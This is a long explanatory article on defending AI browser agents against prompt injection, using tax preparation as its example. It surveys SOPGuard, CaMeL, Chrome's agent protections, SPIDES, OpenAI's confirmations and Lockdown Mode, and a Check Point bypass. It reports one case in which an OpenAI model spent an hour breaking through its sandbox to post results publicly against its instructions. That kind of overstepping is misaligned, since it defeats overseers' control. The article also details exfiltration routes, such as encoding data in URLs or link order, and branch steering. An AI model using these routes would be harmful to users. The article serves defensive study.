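*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its threat model, a user has an agent work on a website that holds private data (the source), then gives it an ordinary task on another website (the sink). The attacker owns the sink or can post on it, and plants a request there for the source's data. The attacker can test attacks on the same browser and see how it responds, but does not know its internal instructions.

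The researchers built a test called SOPBench with ten kinds of source, including banks, email and HR portals, and five kinds of sink: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages were imitations. They tested two research agents (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), an open-source browser called BrowserOS, and two commercial browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

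BrowserOS, running on GPT-5.4, leaked banking data in 27% of runs on Reddit, 100% on Google Forms, and 63% on average across the five sinks. The average rose to 75% when another model refined the planted text over repeated attempts. ChatGPT Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked banking data in nine of 15 runs. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so these percentages may be too high for current products. The Google Forms result is the most relevant to tax returns. The attacker controlled the whole form there, and entering personal details is a normal part of filling in a form.

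Some leaks happened without an attacker. The researchers displayed a source page in a frame inside the sink page, then asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page and write the summary in a text box. It copied private data from the frame every time. But that request is close to an instruction to leak the data. BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other with no planted text.

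### How SOPGuard follows a value

Wang's team then added a rule called SOPGuard to BrowserOS, which applies the same-origin policy to what the agent types. It works in three steps:

1. **Label what the agent reads.** SOPGuard stores the text from each page together with the page's origin.
2. **Label what the agent works out.** If the agent adds up interest from two banks, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items the total came from and gives the total both banks' origins.
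3. **Check before typing.** SOPGuard compares the origins of the text with the origin of the page. If any of them differs, it pauses, names the sites and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

Labeling each new value with every site the agent has visited would make SOPGuard's second step simpler, but a user who had looked at her bank's website in the morning would then get a warning about every comment she asked the agent to write that afternoon.

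SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero throughout SOPBench. However, a transfer does not count as a violation if the user approves it, so the result shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers, not that real users would have refused them.

SOPGuard had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On Mind2Web, a general test of web agents, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 scored 32.8% without SOPGuard and 32.4% with it. Its score fell from 22.0% to 21.2% on a second test and rose from 15.6% to 16.7% on a third. None of these changes was statistically significant. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer with SOPGuard. The scores do not measure how annoying users might find the interruptions.

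The second step is the weakest because it relies on the model to name its own sources. GPT-5.4 did this well, even with data from ten sites. The researchers also tried planting text to make the model attribute the bank's data to the sink. This worked only slightly more often than the original attacks and took many more attempts. SOPGuard still offers a weaker guarantee than a browser, which compares two origins without relying on a model's judgment.

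The rule also seems not to cover personal data that the user puts in the request. SOPGuard labels what the agent reads on web pages and treats unlabeled text as safe to type anywhere. If the woman included her Social Security number in her request, the number would have no label, and SOPGuard would let the agent type it into any website. The agents in LoginTrap had personal data from the start in this way, so SOPGuard might not have protected them.

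### Moving figures from a bank to a tax site

In most web tasks, data rarely moves between sites, so a user can reasonably check each transfer. Preparing a tax return, however, consists mostly of such transfers, and an outright ban would make the task impossible. SOPGuard would pause for each figure from another site. If the return needed 12 figures from her employer, bank and broker, she would get 12 requests, and she would probably stop reading them well before the last one.

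She could instead approve a short list of flows before the agent starts.

| Data | From | To | Who should allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and tax withheld | Payroll site | Wages and withholding fields | The taxpayer, once, at the start |
| Interest | Bank | Interest field | The taxpayer, once, at the start |
| Dividends and losses | Broker | Investment fields | The taxpayer, once, at the start |
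| Refund account number | Bank | Refund fields | The taxpayer, after checking every digit, unless she types it herself |
| Social Security number | The taxpayer | Tax site | Nobody, because she can type it herself when she files |
| Any private figure | Any of these sites | A search engine, help chat or public page | Nobody in advance |

The taxpayer should make these decisions because the data is hers and she knows which bank she uses. The tax site should not make them, because a website can request more data than it needs, as the forms in GapLeak did. The agent should not make them either, because a hijacked agent would approve whatever the attacker wanted. A tax software company could supply the list with the names of the bank, employer and broker left blank, so she would not have to write the rules herself.

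Origins are an awkward unit for such a list. A bank may keep its login page and its statements on different hosts, which the strict comparison treats as unrelated sites. The list would have to include both, and someone would have to update it if the bank moved its statements to another host.

An attacker can still do harm within an allowed flow. Suppose he gets a message with planted text into the woman's inbox on her broker's website. If he uses it to tell the agent to send her Social Security number to his own site, no rule on the list allows that. If he supplies a new refund account number instead, a rule that lets the agent copy anything from the broker to the tax site would allow the change, but a rule limited to the investment fields would block it, because the agent has no reason to take a refund account number from a broker's page. The narrower rule would also block a false overtime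 deduction.

But if the planted text includes a $2,000 loss that never happened, no rule about where data can go would stop the agent from entering it, because the figure comes from the right site and goes into the right field.

### The lethal trifecta

Restricting what an agent can do overall is simpler than tracking every value. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use planted text to make an agent with all three send out private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

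An agent that prepares tax returns easily ends up with all three. It holds the woman's W-2, reads a PDF from a stranger and can open web pages. She can't withhold her private data, because the agent needs it to prepare the return. She could try to keep out untrusted content by downloading every document herself and blocking the agent from email and the open web. But even her bank's website may show text from other people, such as a note attached to a payment.

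Removing the agent's ability to send data out is easier. The agent would draft the return offline, and she would file it. Willison points out that an agent can leak data just by loading an image or giving the user a link to click, so the restriction has to cover these indirect routes as well as email.

The trifecta concerns only stolen data, so avoiding it would not stop planted text from changing the refund account on the draft.

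### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea and covers harmful actions as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

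If an agent needs all three without starting a new session with an empty prompt, it should not work autonomously. It needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

There are three ways to apply this to the tax return. With A and B, the agent reads all the documents, but the woman must approve its actions. With B and C, it can fill in and file the return by itself but reads only documents from sources she trusts, which excludes the corrected statement that arrived by email. With A and C, it can look up tax rules online or fill in a calculator with made-up wages, but it has no access to her records.

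She could also combine two of these. Meta allows an agent to start with A and C, then switch permanently to working with private data and no communication. The agent might read about the overtime deduction on the web, lose its internet access, and only then open her W-2. An instruction planted on a web page would still be in the agent's prompt and could make it falsify the draft, but the agent could not send her data anywhere. Starting a new session would also remove the instruction.

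It is unclear whether typing a number into a draft counts as changing state. In Meta's travel-assistant example, the user confirms actions such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. Filing a return is clearly similar, but filling in a field may not be. If only filing needs approval, a false account number can stay in the draft until the user is asked to approve the filing. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly and that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes.

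### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates choosing actions from reading documents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent opens any document or page. The second model reads the documents and pages but can only return the values that the program requests.

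Ordinary software then runs the program. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and the software checks these records against a set of policies before every action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models prevents planted text from changing which actions the agent takes, while the records restrict which data the agent can use in those actions.

For the tax return, the planner might write a program that copies her wages from box 1 of the W-2 and the year's interest from the bank's statement into the return, then leaves it as a draft. An instruction in the brokerage statement to email her Social Security number would have no effect, because the program has no step for sending email. If the program included a step to enter the refund account number, a policy could require that number to come from her or her bank.

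CaMeL would also block some useful requests. She could not tell the agent to "do whatever the IRS asks for in this letter", because the steps would then come from a document. And if one of her files turned out to be a K-1 from a partnership, the agent could handle it only if the planner had already written a branch for that case.

Hidden text can still make the second model return a wrong value. If the model returns $9,000 in dividends instead of $900, the program will enter $9,000 in the correct field, and the record will correctly list the brokerage statement as the source.

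### The sites Chrome's agent may use

Google uses a coarser version of these ideas in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to websites relevant to its task. One list contains sites the agent may read, and another contains sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that has no access to untrusted web content chooses which sites to add. If a page includes a frame from a site on neither list, Chrome does not pass the frame to the model, so the leak in the frame test could not happen.

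The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may click and type. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August account of Chrome's protections, still describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but does not mention separate lists.

In the tax task, Chrome could allow the bank, the payroll site and the tax site, and block the agent from all other sites. That would prevent it from posting her balance on an unrelated forum. But the lists do not control how data moves between allowed sites. If the agent could type on both the broker's site and the tax site, it could copy her bank balance into a message to the broker. The bank would probably also need to be on the list of sites where the agent can click, because the agent has to click through menus to find the interest statement, and the same permission might let it click "transfer".

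Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, including banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and blocks any that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the raw page, so planted text cannot reach it directly. This also makes it unlikely to detect a wrong dividend figure.

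### Whether the agents remain useful

Critics worry that these designs prevent too much ordinary work. In tests of CaMeL, the amount of work lost depends heavily on the kind of task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use well-defined tools, such as one for sending email. Clicking through screens is harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that an average plan needed about five tool calls on AgentDojo but 41 when they adapted CaMeL to control a computer. Nearly every call needed a branch in case the screen did not match the plan.

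Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected agent, but that figure makes it sound more reliable than it is. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling the computer, it completed 62 of 109 tasks when it could try each one five times, but only 31 on the first attempt. Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one succeeded, and a taxpayer with five different drafts may not be able to. Better planning models should reduce the loss, since the researchers found that results depended mostly on the planning model.

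Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on newer models in *SPIDES*. They argue that a same-origin rule is not enough to protect users, because an agent can post private account details in a public comment on the same site. They also consider the rule unnecessary, since many legitimate tasks move data between sites. Their design, SPIDES, labels each part of a page by whether its text is trustworthy and which sites may receive it. It hides untrusted and private text from the main model until the model requests it. Once the model has seen untrusted text, the user must approve any action that could use her account.

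The test had 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on 28 imitation websites. It also included UCM, an earlier design that hides text written by a site's users and lets a separate model return only simple values, such as a number. The percentages below combine results that Zverev and colleagues report for different kinds of task and attack.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5.5 |
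|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 91% | 57% | 58% |
| SOPGuard | 58% | 93% | 53% | 58% |
| UCM | 6% | 68% | 5% | 49% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 86% | 0% | 67% |

These attack rates are much higher than the 2.87% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol because the researchers replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's whenever a planted instruction reached the model. For most of the attacks, the table therefore shows what the surrounding software would stop if the model offered no resistance. SOPGuard's results also include many attacks it was not built to stop. Half of the attacks aimed to cause a harmful action rather than steal data, and nearly half stayed within one site.

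SPIDES completed slightly fewer tasks than the unprotected agent with GPT-5.6 Sol but more with Claude Opus 5.5, so protection does not always make an agent less useful. Part of the gain with Opus came from avoiding another safeguard. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some tasks because the model could see passwords or phishing messages, which SPIDES hid from it.

The protection also takes some of the user's time and adds to the cost. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Model fees with SPIDES were an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as without it. A tax return would probably need more approvals than the average task because many of its figures come from other sites.

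### Who writes the policies

Most of these designs leave much of the work of deciding which data flows are safe to people outside the research team. SPIDES depends on website operators to label their pages, including every review, message and account number. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a missing label could do more harm than the inconvenience a missing description causes some visitors. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as both trustworthy and public, so a missing label could expose an account number.

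The user also has to list the sites she trusts. If she left her bank off the list, SPIDES would treat her balance as public information.

CaMeL also needs policies, which *CaMeLoT* criticises as "temporally local", meaning roughly that each one applies to a single moment in the agent's work. But some sensible rules for a tax return concern the order of events. For example, the agent should not file after changing a figure the taxpayer has already approved.

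Labels can also spread until they block nearly everything. A taxpayer's refund is calculated from her wages, interest and deductions, so it inherits the restrictions on all of them. If she asked the agent to email her husband the amount, the software would have to refuse or ask her. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this problem label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, they simulated groups of agents that share a task. Giving the sensitive steps to particular agents slowed the spread, as did letting agents communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, but neither could stop it completely.

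Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need declassification, which means removing a restriction under controlled conditions. For example, a rule could let a tax agent tell her husband the refund amount but nothing else from the return. The study did not run any language models, so it shows how labels spread through a network but not how much work the labels would stop a real agent from doing.

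Tax preparation may be one of the easier tasks to write policies for. Millions of people file the same forms, most figures come from a few kinds of document, and each figure belongs in a known field. A company could write one list of permitted data flows and reuse it for all its customers. A general-purpose agent has no such list because its tasks vary too much, from booking a holiday to disputing a bill.

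### Attacks that move no private data

An attacker may not need any of the user's data. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise a page about a billing system. A planted note on the page says the work cannot continue until someone completes an access review, and a link leads to a consent screen on another site. The agent can then approve access that the user never mentioned. SOPGuard checks the text an agent types, so it would probably miss a click on "approve". A tax agent that made the same mistake could give a stranger's app access to the woman's email.

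CaMeL would block that attack unless the original plan included a step for approving access. But Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes choose which of a plan's steps the agent takes, an attack they call branch steering. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices because many websites display them. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Extra checks of the page's code and of screenshots did not reliably stop this. The attacker is still limited to actions in the plan, so the attack is much less dangerous if the plan cannot file a return or send email.

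False information is harder to stop than planted instructions. Six of the 56 attacks in the SPIDES test contained no instruction and only gave the agent false information to act on. UCM blocked every attack that used an instruction, but between 43% and 63% of the attacks with false information succeeded, depending on the model. SPIDES blocked them all by asking for approval before the agent acted on anything untrusted.

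That result depends on the person who approves the action. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who could always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. A real taxpayer who sees a $2,000 loss on a convincing brokerage statement would probably approve it.

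## ChatGPT's confirmation requests and Lockdown Mode

SOPGuard, SPIDES and Meta's Rule of Two all require a person to approve or refuse some of an agent's actions. OpenAI has built such confirmation requests into its agents since January 2025 and has published figures on how often the agents ask when they should. It has also released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that blocks some actions outright, so neither the model nor the user has to judge them.

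### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator was an agent that used a web browser through screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. Before its release, OpenAI tested it for mistakes the model made on its own, with no attacker involved. OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

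OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before it finished any action with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the time when it should have.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the share of cases in which the model asked for confirmation, so the estimate probably assumes that users catch every mistake they are asked to confirm. If they caught only half, the reduction would be 46%, and about seven of the 13 errors would still have gone through.

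Operator also refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks 94% of the time in a test. It asked for the user's confirmation before entering login details, according to OpenAI's announcement of the underlying model. On email services and some other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It worked on its own computer and prompted the user to log in when a website required it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation 91.0% of the time when it should have, about the same as two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test counted many correct cases as failures. The rates were higher for the most critical actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions,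 and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

Filing a tax return is not on that list. It resembles a financial transaction if the taxpayer owes money, but a return that claims a refund moves no money when the agent submits it. The rate for filing could therefore be closer to 91% than to 100%.

ChatGPT agent was weaker than the later version of Operator on at least one safeguard. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for Operator. All these rates are now out of date because OpenAI's current agents run on much newer models.

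### Dots, which work while the user is away

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, runs on GPT-6 Astra, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. It can also use the customer's computer, but only with permission. At first, individuals needed the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI opened dots to the much cheaper Plus plan on 2 December.

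The cloud computer limits some kinds of damage. In the PleaseFix attacks, Comet's assistant opened files on the user's own computer. A hijacked dot could not open files on a taxpayer's laptop unless she had connected the laptop, but it could still reach the documents she uploads and the accounts she connects.

Dots rely more on rules that the user sets in advance, because watch mode would make little sense for an agent meant to work overnight. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which define what a dot can do on its own, and a separate check before the dot acts. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests wording for such instructions, for example that a dot may draft emails but must not send one until the user has approved the exact text and recipients, and that approval of one message does not cover later ones.

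An instruction in ordinary English still depends on a model to interpret it. Tom's Guide describes a firmer safeguard for ChatGPT Wallet, where purchases require biometric verification, such as a fingerprint, that a hijacked model cannot supply. However, a dot can also make approved purchases with a card already saved on a shop's website.

Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with saved logins once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model never sees the password when the dot uses the password manager 1Password. This is safer than pasting a password into a chat, where planted text could lead the agent to repeat the password elsewhere.

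But the user approves only the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the browser's cookies. If she lets it sign in to her bank's website to fetch an interest statement, it may still have access an hour later, when it opens a PDF from a stranger. Hiding the password wouldn't protect her then, because the dot would already be signed in as her.

Dots also have a proactive mode, in which they look for useful information without being asked. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot in this mode can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Custom Rules cannot loosen these limits.

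Read-only access greatly reduces what an attacker can do overnight. It does not stop a dot from reading a stranger's email and saving something misleading in its notes, which might influence its later work when it has more tools. ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory in a similar way. It is unknown whether the same thing could happen with a dot, but users would find it hard to discover because they currently cannot view or edit a dot's individual memories.

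A reporter for the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) used a dot for a week. It sorted an overflowing inbox and left the final click on "delete" to the reporter, which put the confirmation in the right place, just before an action that is hard to undo. It also built a calendar of economic events, but the reporter had to check the dates and times before using them. So a person may have plenty to check even when the agent never asks for approval.

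### What a useful confirmation shows

A confirmation request can prevent harm only if the user learns what will really happen in time to stop it, and does not get so many requests that she stops reading them.

The confirmation request "Submit return?" fails the first test. The woman whose brokerage statement contained hidden text knows she wants to submit her return, but she doesn't know that the draft lists someone else's bank account. The question gives her no reason to hesitate, so she would click "yes", even though her signature makes her responsible for everything on the form.

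A better screen would list the important entries next to last year's and show where each came from. In this invented example, the hidden text has changed both the overtime deduction and the refund account.

| Item | This year's draft | Last year's return | Source of this year's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $61,200 | $59,400 | W-2, box 1 |
| Overtime deduction | $5,000 | None | Brokerage statement, page 2 |
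| Refund | $3,600 | $2,850 | Calculated from the draft |
| Refund account | Ends in 4417 | Ends in 8052 | Brokerage statement, page 2 |

She has two reasons to stop at the last row. The account has changed, and the new number came from a broker, which should have no say in where her refund goes. The source of the overtime deduction is just as odd. She can find both problems in less than a minute without knowing any tax law. A real screen should show the full account number so she can compare every digit with her bank's records.

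The comparison would also catch some accidental mistakes. When Operator had to copy random-looking strings, such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses, it almost always read them from the screen and retyped them, which led to errors. A bank account number is the same kind of string. Current models read images better, but a single wrong digit can still misdirect a refund.

Ordinary software should build this screen from the draft. If the agent writes the summary, the planted text that changed the account number can also make the agent describe the new account as "your usual account". The software can keep last year's return for the comparison without showing it to the model, so the extra check doesn't have to expose more private data.

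Even this screen would not expose a forged document like the one with the false $2,000 loss, because the loss and its source would both look normal.

A confirmation request just before filing comes in time to protect the refund, but not a Social Security number that the agent typed into a refund calculator the previous afternoon. To protect the number, the software would have had to request confirmation before sending it to the calculator's website, and identify both the number and the site in the request.

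Finally, the agent must not be able to switch the request off, as ChatGPT's agent builder did in the AgentForger attack.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them or look for ways to avoid them. Some of the evidence comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which by default works in a restricted area of the computer and has to ask before doing anything outside it, including many routine network requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users responded by switching to a mode with no restrictions. Some wrote very broad exceptions, and a sizable minority within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others approved commands they did not fully understand.

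These users worked at a company that builds AI agents, and taxpayers are unlikely to be more careful with requests about an unfamiliar form. The researchers show that users avoid interruptions, but they do not report how many harmful commands people approved, so their account does not show how much damage resulted.

People click without reading partly because they get many requests and few are worth rejecting. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went outside the restricted area and would have required approval. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 and rejected seven, so by its standard, somebody who approved everything would have been right 99% of the time. Reading all 720 requests at ten seconds each would have taken two hours.

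The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argued in 2026 that human oversight is not enough. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted instructions in software code and had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check the code for security problems. The agents ran the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The institute argues that tighter restrictions with human approval would not solve the problem, because developers under time pressure may trust the agent too readily or tire of its prompts, and then cannot intervene meaningfully.

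The experiment supports the claim that planted text can defeat an agent's existing safeguards. It supports the claim about people less strongly, because it tested attacks on the agents and did not measure how attentively developers read approval requests. The evidence from Codex partly addresses that question and tends to support AI Now's position.

Designers choose how many confirmation requests users receive. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review, which sends each action outside the restricted area to a second agent instead of the user. This reviewer considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. In a sample of 10,000 actions, it rejected seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of those rejections and stopped to ask a person about the other three. With Auto-review, Codex sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

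A taxpayer's situation also differs from a developer's. She files once a year, usually with weeks to spare, and might need to approve only the finished return. She also knows her own bank account number, which no reviewing model can verify with certainty.

AI Now could answer that the reviewer is another language model with the same weakness. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review rejected 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection but only 90.3% of those caused by an overeager agent. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this and do not expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

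The reply therefore works only if preventing the most dangerous actions does not depend on a tired person or a second model. Software could block a tax agent from filing a return or sending out a Social Security number, leave routine steps to automated review, and show the taxpayer one detailed screen at the end. AI Now objects most strongly to agents that read untrusted material while they can run code or reach security-critical services. Much of that objection would not apply to an agent that only drafts a return from uploaded files.

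Agents can also exceed their permissions without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had found a better way to train a small language model, as part of a public project called NanoGPT. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the project's instructions tell contributors to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

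Nobody wrote the project's instructions to deceive an AI. A tax agent could face the same kind of conflict if its user told it to stop after drafting a return and the IRS told taxpayers to submit their returns by 15 April. OpenAI concludes that controls need to cover an agent's whole course of action, because many existing controls check only one action at a time. The case also shows that an approval step protects the user only if the agent has no other way to reach the same result.

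### How opening a link can send data out

Confirmation requests usually cover actions that people recognise as sending something, such as emailing a file or submitting a form. Opening a web page also sends data to the site's server, although it looks more harmless.

A web address can contain data as well as the name of a site. When someone uses a search engine, for example, the search words normally appear at the end of the results page's address, and the browser sends them to the search engine's server when it requests the page. In the same way, if planted text leads an agent to add the woman's Social Security number to the end of an address on the attacker's site, the attacker's server receives the number as soon as the agent opens the page, even if the page is blank. She would see at most that the agent had visited another website.

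Restricting the agent to addresses that already appear on a page would stop it from adding data to them, but it could still leak a Social Security number through the order in which it opened them. A page could offer ten links, one for each digit, and the agent would spell out the number in nine visits. A filter that searched each address for the number would find nothing, because no single address would contain it.

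A prompt injection can look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 example that researchers reported to the company. The text resembled a routine email about a corporate restructuring and included a request to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI compares these attacks to deceiving human staff and says that filters for hostile text usually miss the well-developed ones.

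OpenAI therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can do. It gives the example of a customer service worker whose computer system caps the refunds they can issue. ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, designed to detect when a link would send out information the assistant learned in the conversation. When it does, ChatGPT either blocks the request and looks for another way to do the task, or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

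This second option meets the conditions for a useful confirmation better than most, because the user sees the actual data before it is sent and OpenAI says such cases are rare. However, the user gets this request only if Safe Url detects the transfer.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode removes routes through which data could leave, so it does not depend on detecting attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare customers. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, where users can switch it on under Settings > Security.

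The table lists what it limits or turns off, and what a taxpayer would notice.

| Feature | Effect on preparing a return |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, so it may miss a recent change to an IRS form |
| Agent Mode | It cannot fill in a form on a tax website |
| Deep Research | It cannot write a long researched report on a deduction |
| Live connectors | She may have to upload documents instead of letting ChatGPT find them in her email |
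| File downloads | She has to download any missing form herself |
| Web images in answers | She sees no pictures from websites, and loading one can no longer carry data out |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | A calculator that ChatGPT builds for her cannot contact other sites |

Stored pages block the attack through links, including the version that uses ten links. When ChatGPT requests a page, it gets a copy from OpenAI's own network, so the attacker's server never receives a request. Even if the planted text leads the model to try to send the number, the software has no way to send it.

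OpenAI calls such limits deterministic, meaning they work the same way every time. Repeated attempts might eventually get an attacker past a model's training, but not past a blocked connection.

A company's administrator decides which apps, and which actions within them, remain available to employees in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's help page advises administrators to consider the risk of data theft for each one. If an accounting firm allowed its agent both to read a document store and to send email, it would reopen a route for data theft that the mode had closed.

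When OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, it said most users didn't need it and aimed it at people such as executives and security teams. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because it removes one part of his lethal trifecta without relying on an AI system that an attacker could also subvert. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. Taxpayers are rarely prominent targets, but during filing season they may give ChatGPT their most sensitive documents. It seems reasonable for them to use Lockdown Mode for that work even if they don't need it the rest of the year.

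The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the feature a band-aid rather than a fix for prompt injection. OpenAI also admits, in a passage Willison quotes, that planted text in an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Lockdown Mode addresses only one of the three kinds of damage the false brokerage statement could do, the theft of the Social Security number. ChatGPT could still give her a false deduction or the wrong refund account, and she might copy either onto her return.

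OpenAI's June list also predates dots, so a user who wants to combine the two should check how the setting applies to them.

### The bypass that Check Point found

On 5 November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page it has written, and OpenAI isolated these previews so that they could not contact other sites without the user's consent. But The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that a preview could open a popup window that was not isolated. Content in that window could send data out even with Lockdown Mode on.

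The attacker first had to get the victim to use something he had prepared, such as a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. He could then steal messages from the conversation, show a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware if the victim downloaded it, or send a logged-out user to a fake login page.

According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, an attacker could steal messages without the user clicking anything only in ChatGPT Classic, the old desktop app. There, chatting with the attacker's version of ChatGPT was enough to send him the messages, and nothing on the screen showed it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* doesn't describe access to an "entire chat history", although its headline mentions it. Even one stolen conversation could harm a taxpayer if she had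 typed her income and bank details into it.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, seven weeks before the disclosure, by removing the two permissions that had allowed it. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the technique no longer worked. OpenAI will close ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027.

The Hacker News also reports that another company, Parameter Labs, had disclosed a separate flaw in the same preview feature a week earlier. A victim who opened a shared chat and clicked once on its preview could lose control of her account.

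In both cases the attacker used a part of the product that the restrictions did not fully cover, and so did not have to defeat the model's judgement. PleaseFix got around Comet's ban on opening local files in much the same way. Such a gap is serious while it lasts, but engineers can find its exact cause, close it and test the repair, which they cannot do when a model follows a well-worded instruction.

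### What a taxpayer can do now

Someone who wants an agent's help this filing season can avoid the worst outcomes even with current products, and most of the precautions take a few minutes.

She can start with a new, separate ChatGPT account, which would have no connected apps or memories. Dots, ChatGPT and Codex share plugin permissions, according to Search Engine Journal, so a mailbox she connected to her existing account months ago may be available to a dot that prepares her return. If she only needs help reading documents and working out figures, a free account in Lockdown Mode may be enough. A separate email address for tax documents also helps, because an agent with access to it would not find her password resets or her doctor's messages.

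Next, she should get each form directly from her employer's, bank's or broker's website, and treat an unexpected correction sent by email as suspect until she finds the same document there. She can also check a PDF for hidden text by copying everything on the page into a plain text editor, where white text becomes visible. This won't reveal words that are part of an image.

Before uploading anything, she should remove her Social Security number and bank account numbers. A black rectangle drawn over a number in a PDF often leaves the text underneath, where software can still read it. The same copy-and-paste test shows whether the number is gone. In the PYMNTS test of Perplexity's Computer, the agent completed a return without a Social Security number, so she may lose nothing by withholding hers.

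She should ask for a draft and keep the agent away from the filing service. It is worth telling the agent not to file, but the model could ignore or misread that instruction. If the agent has no login for the filing website, and she never approves the use of a saved one, it cannot file from her account. She can then enter the figures herself and compare each with its source document. A return with a W-2 and one or two other forms has perhaps a dozen numbers to check. Someone with rental property or a partnership has more to check and more reason to pay an accountant to review the draft.

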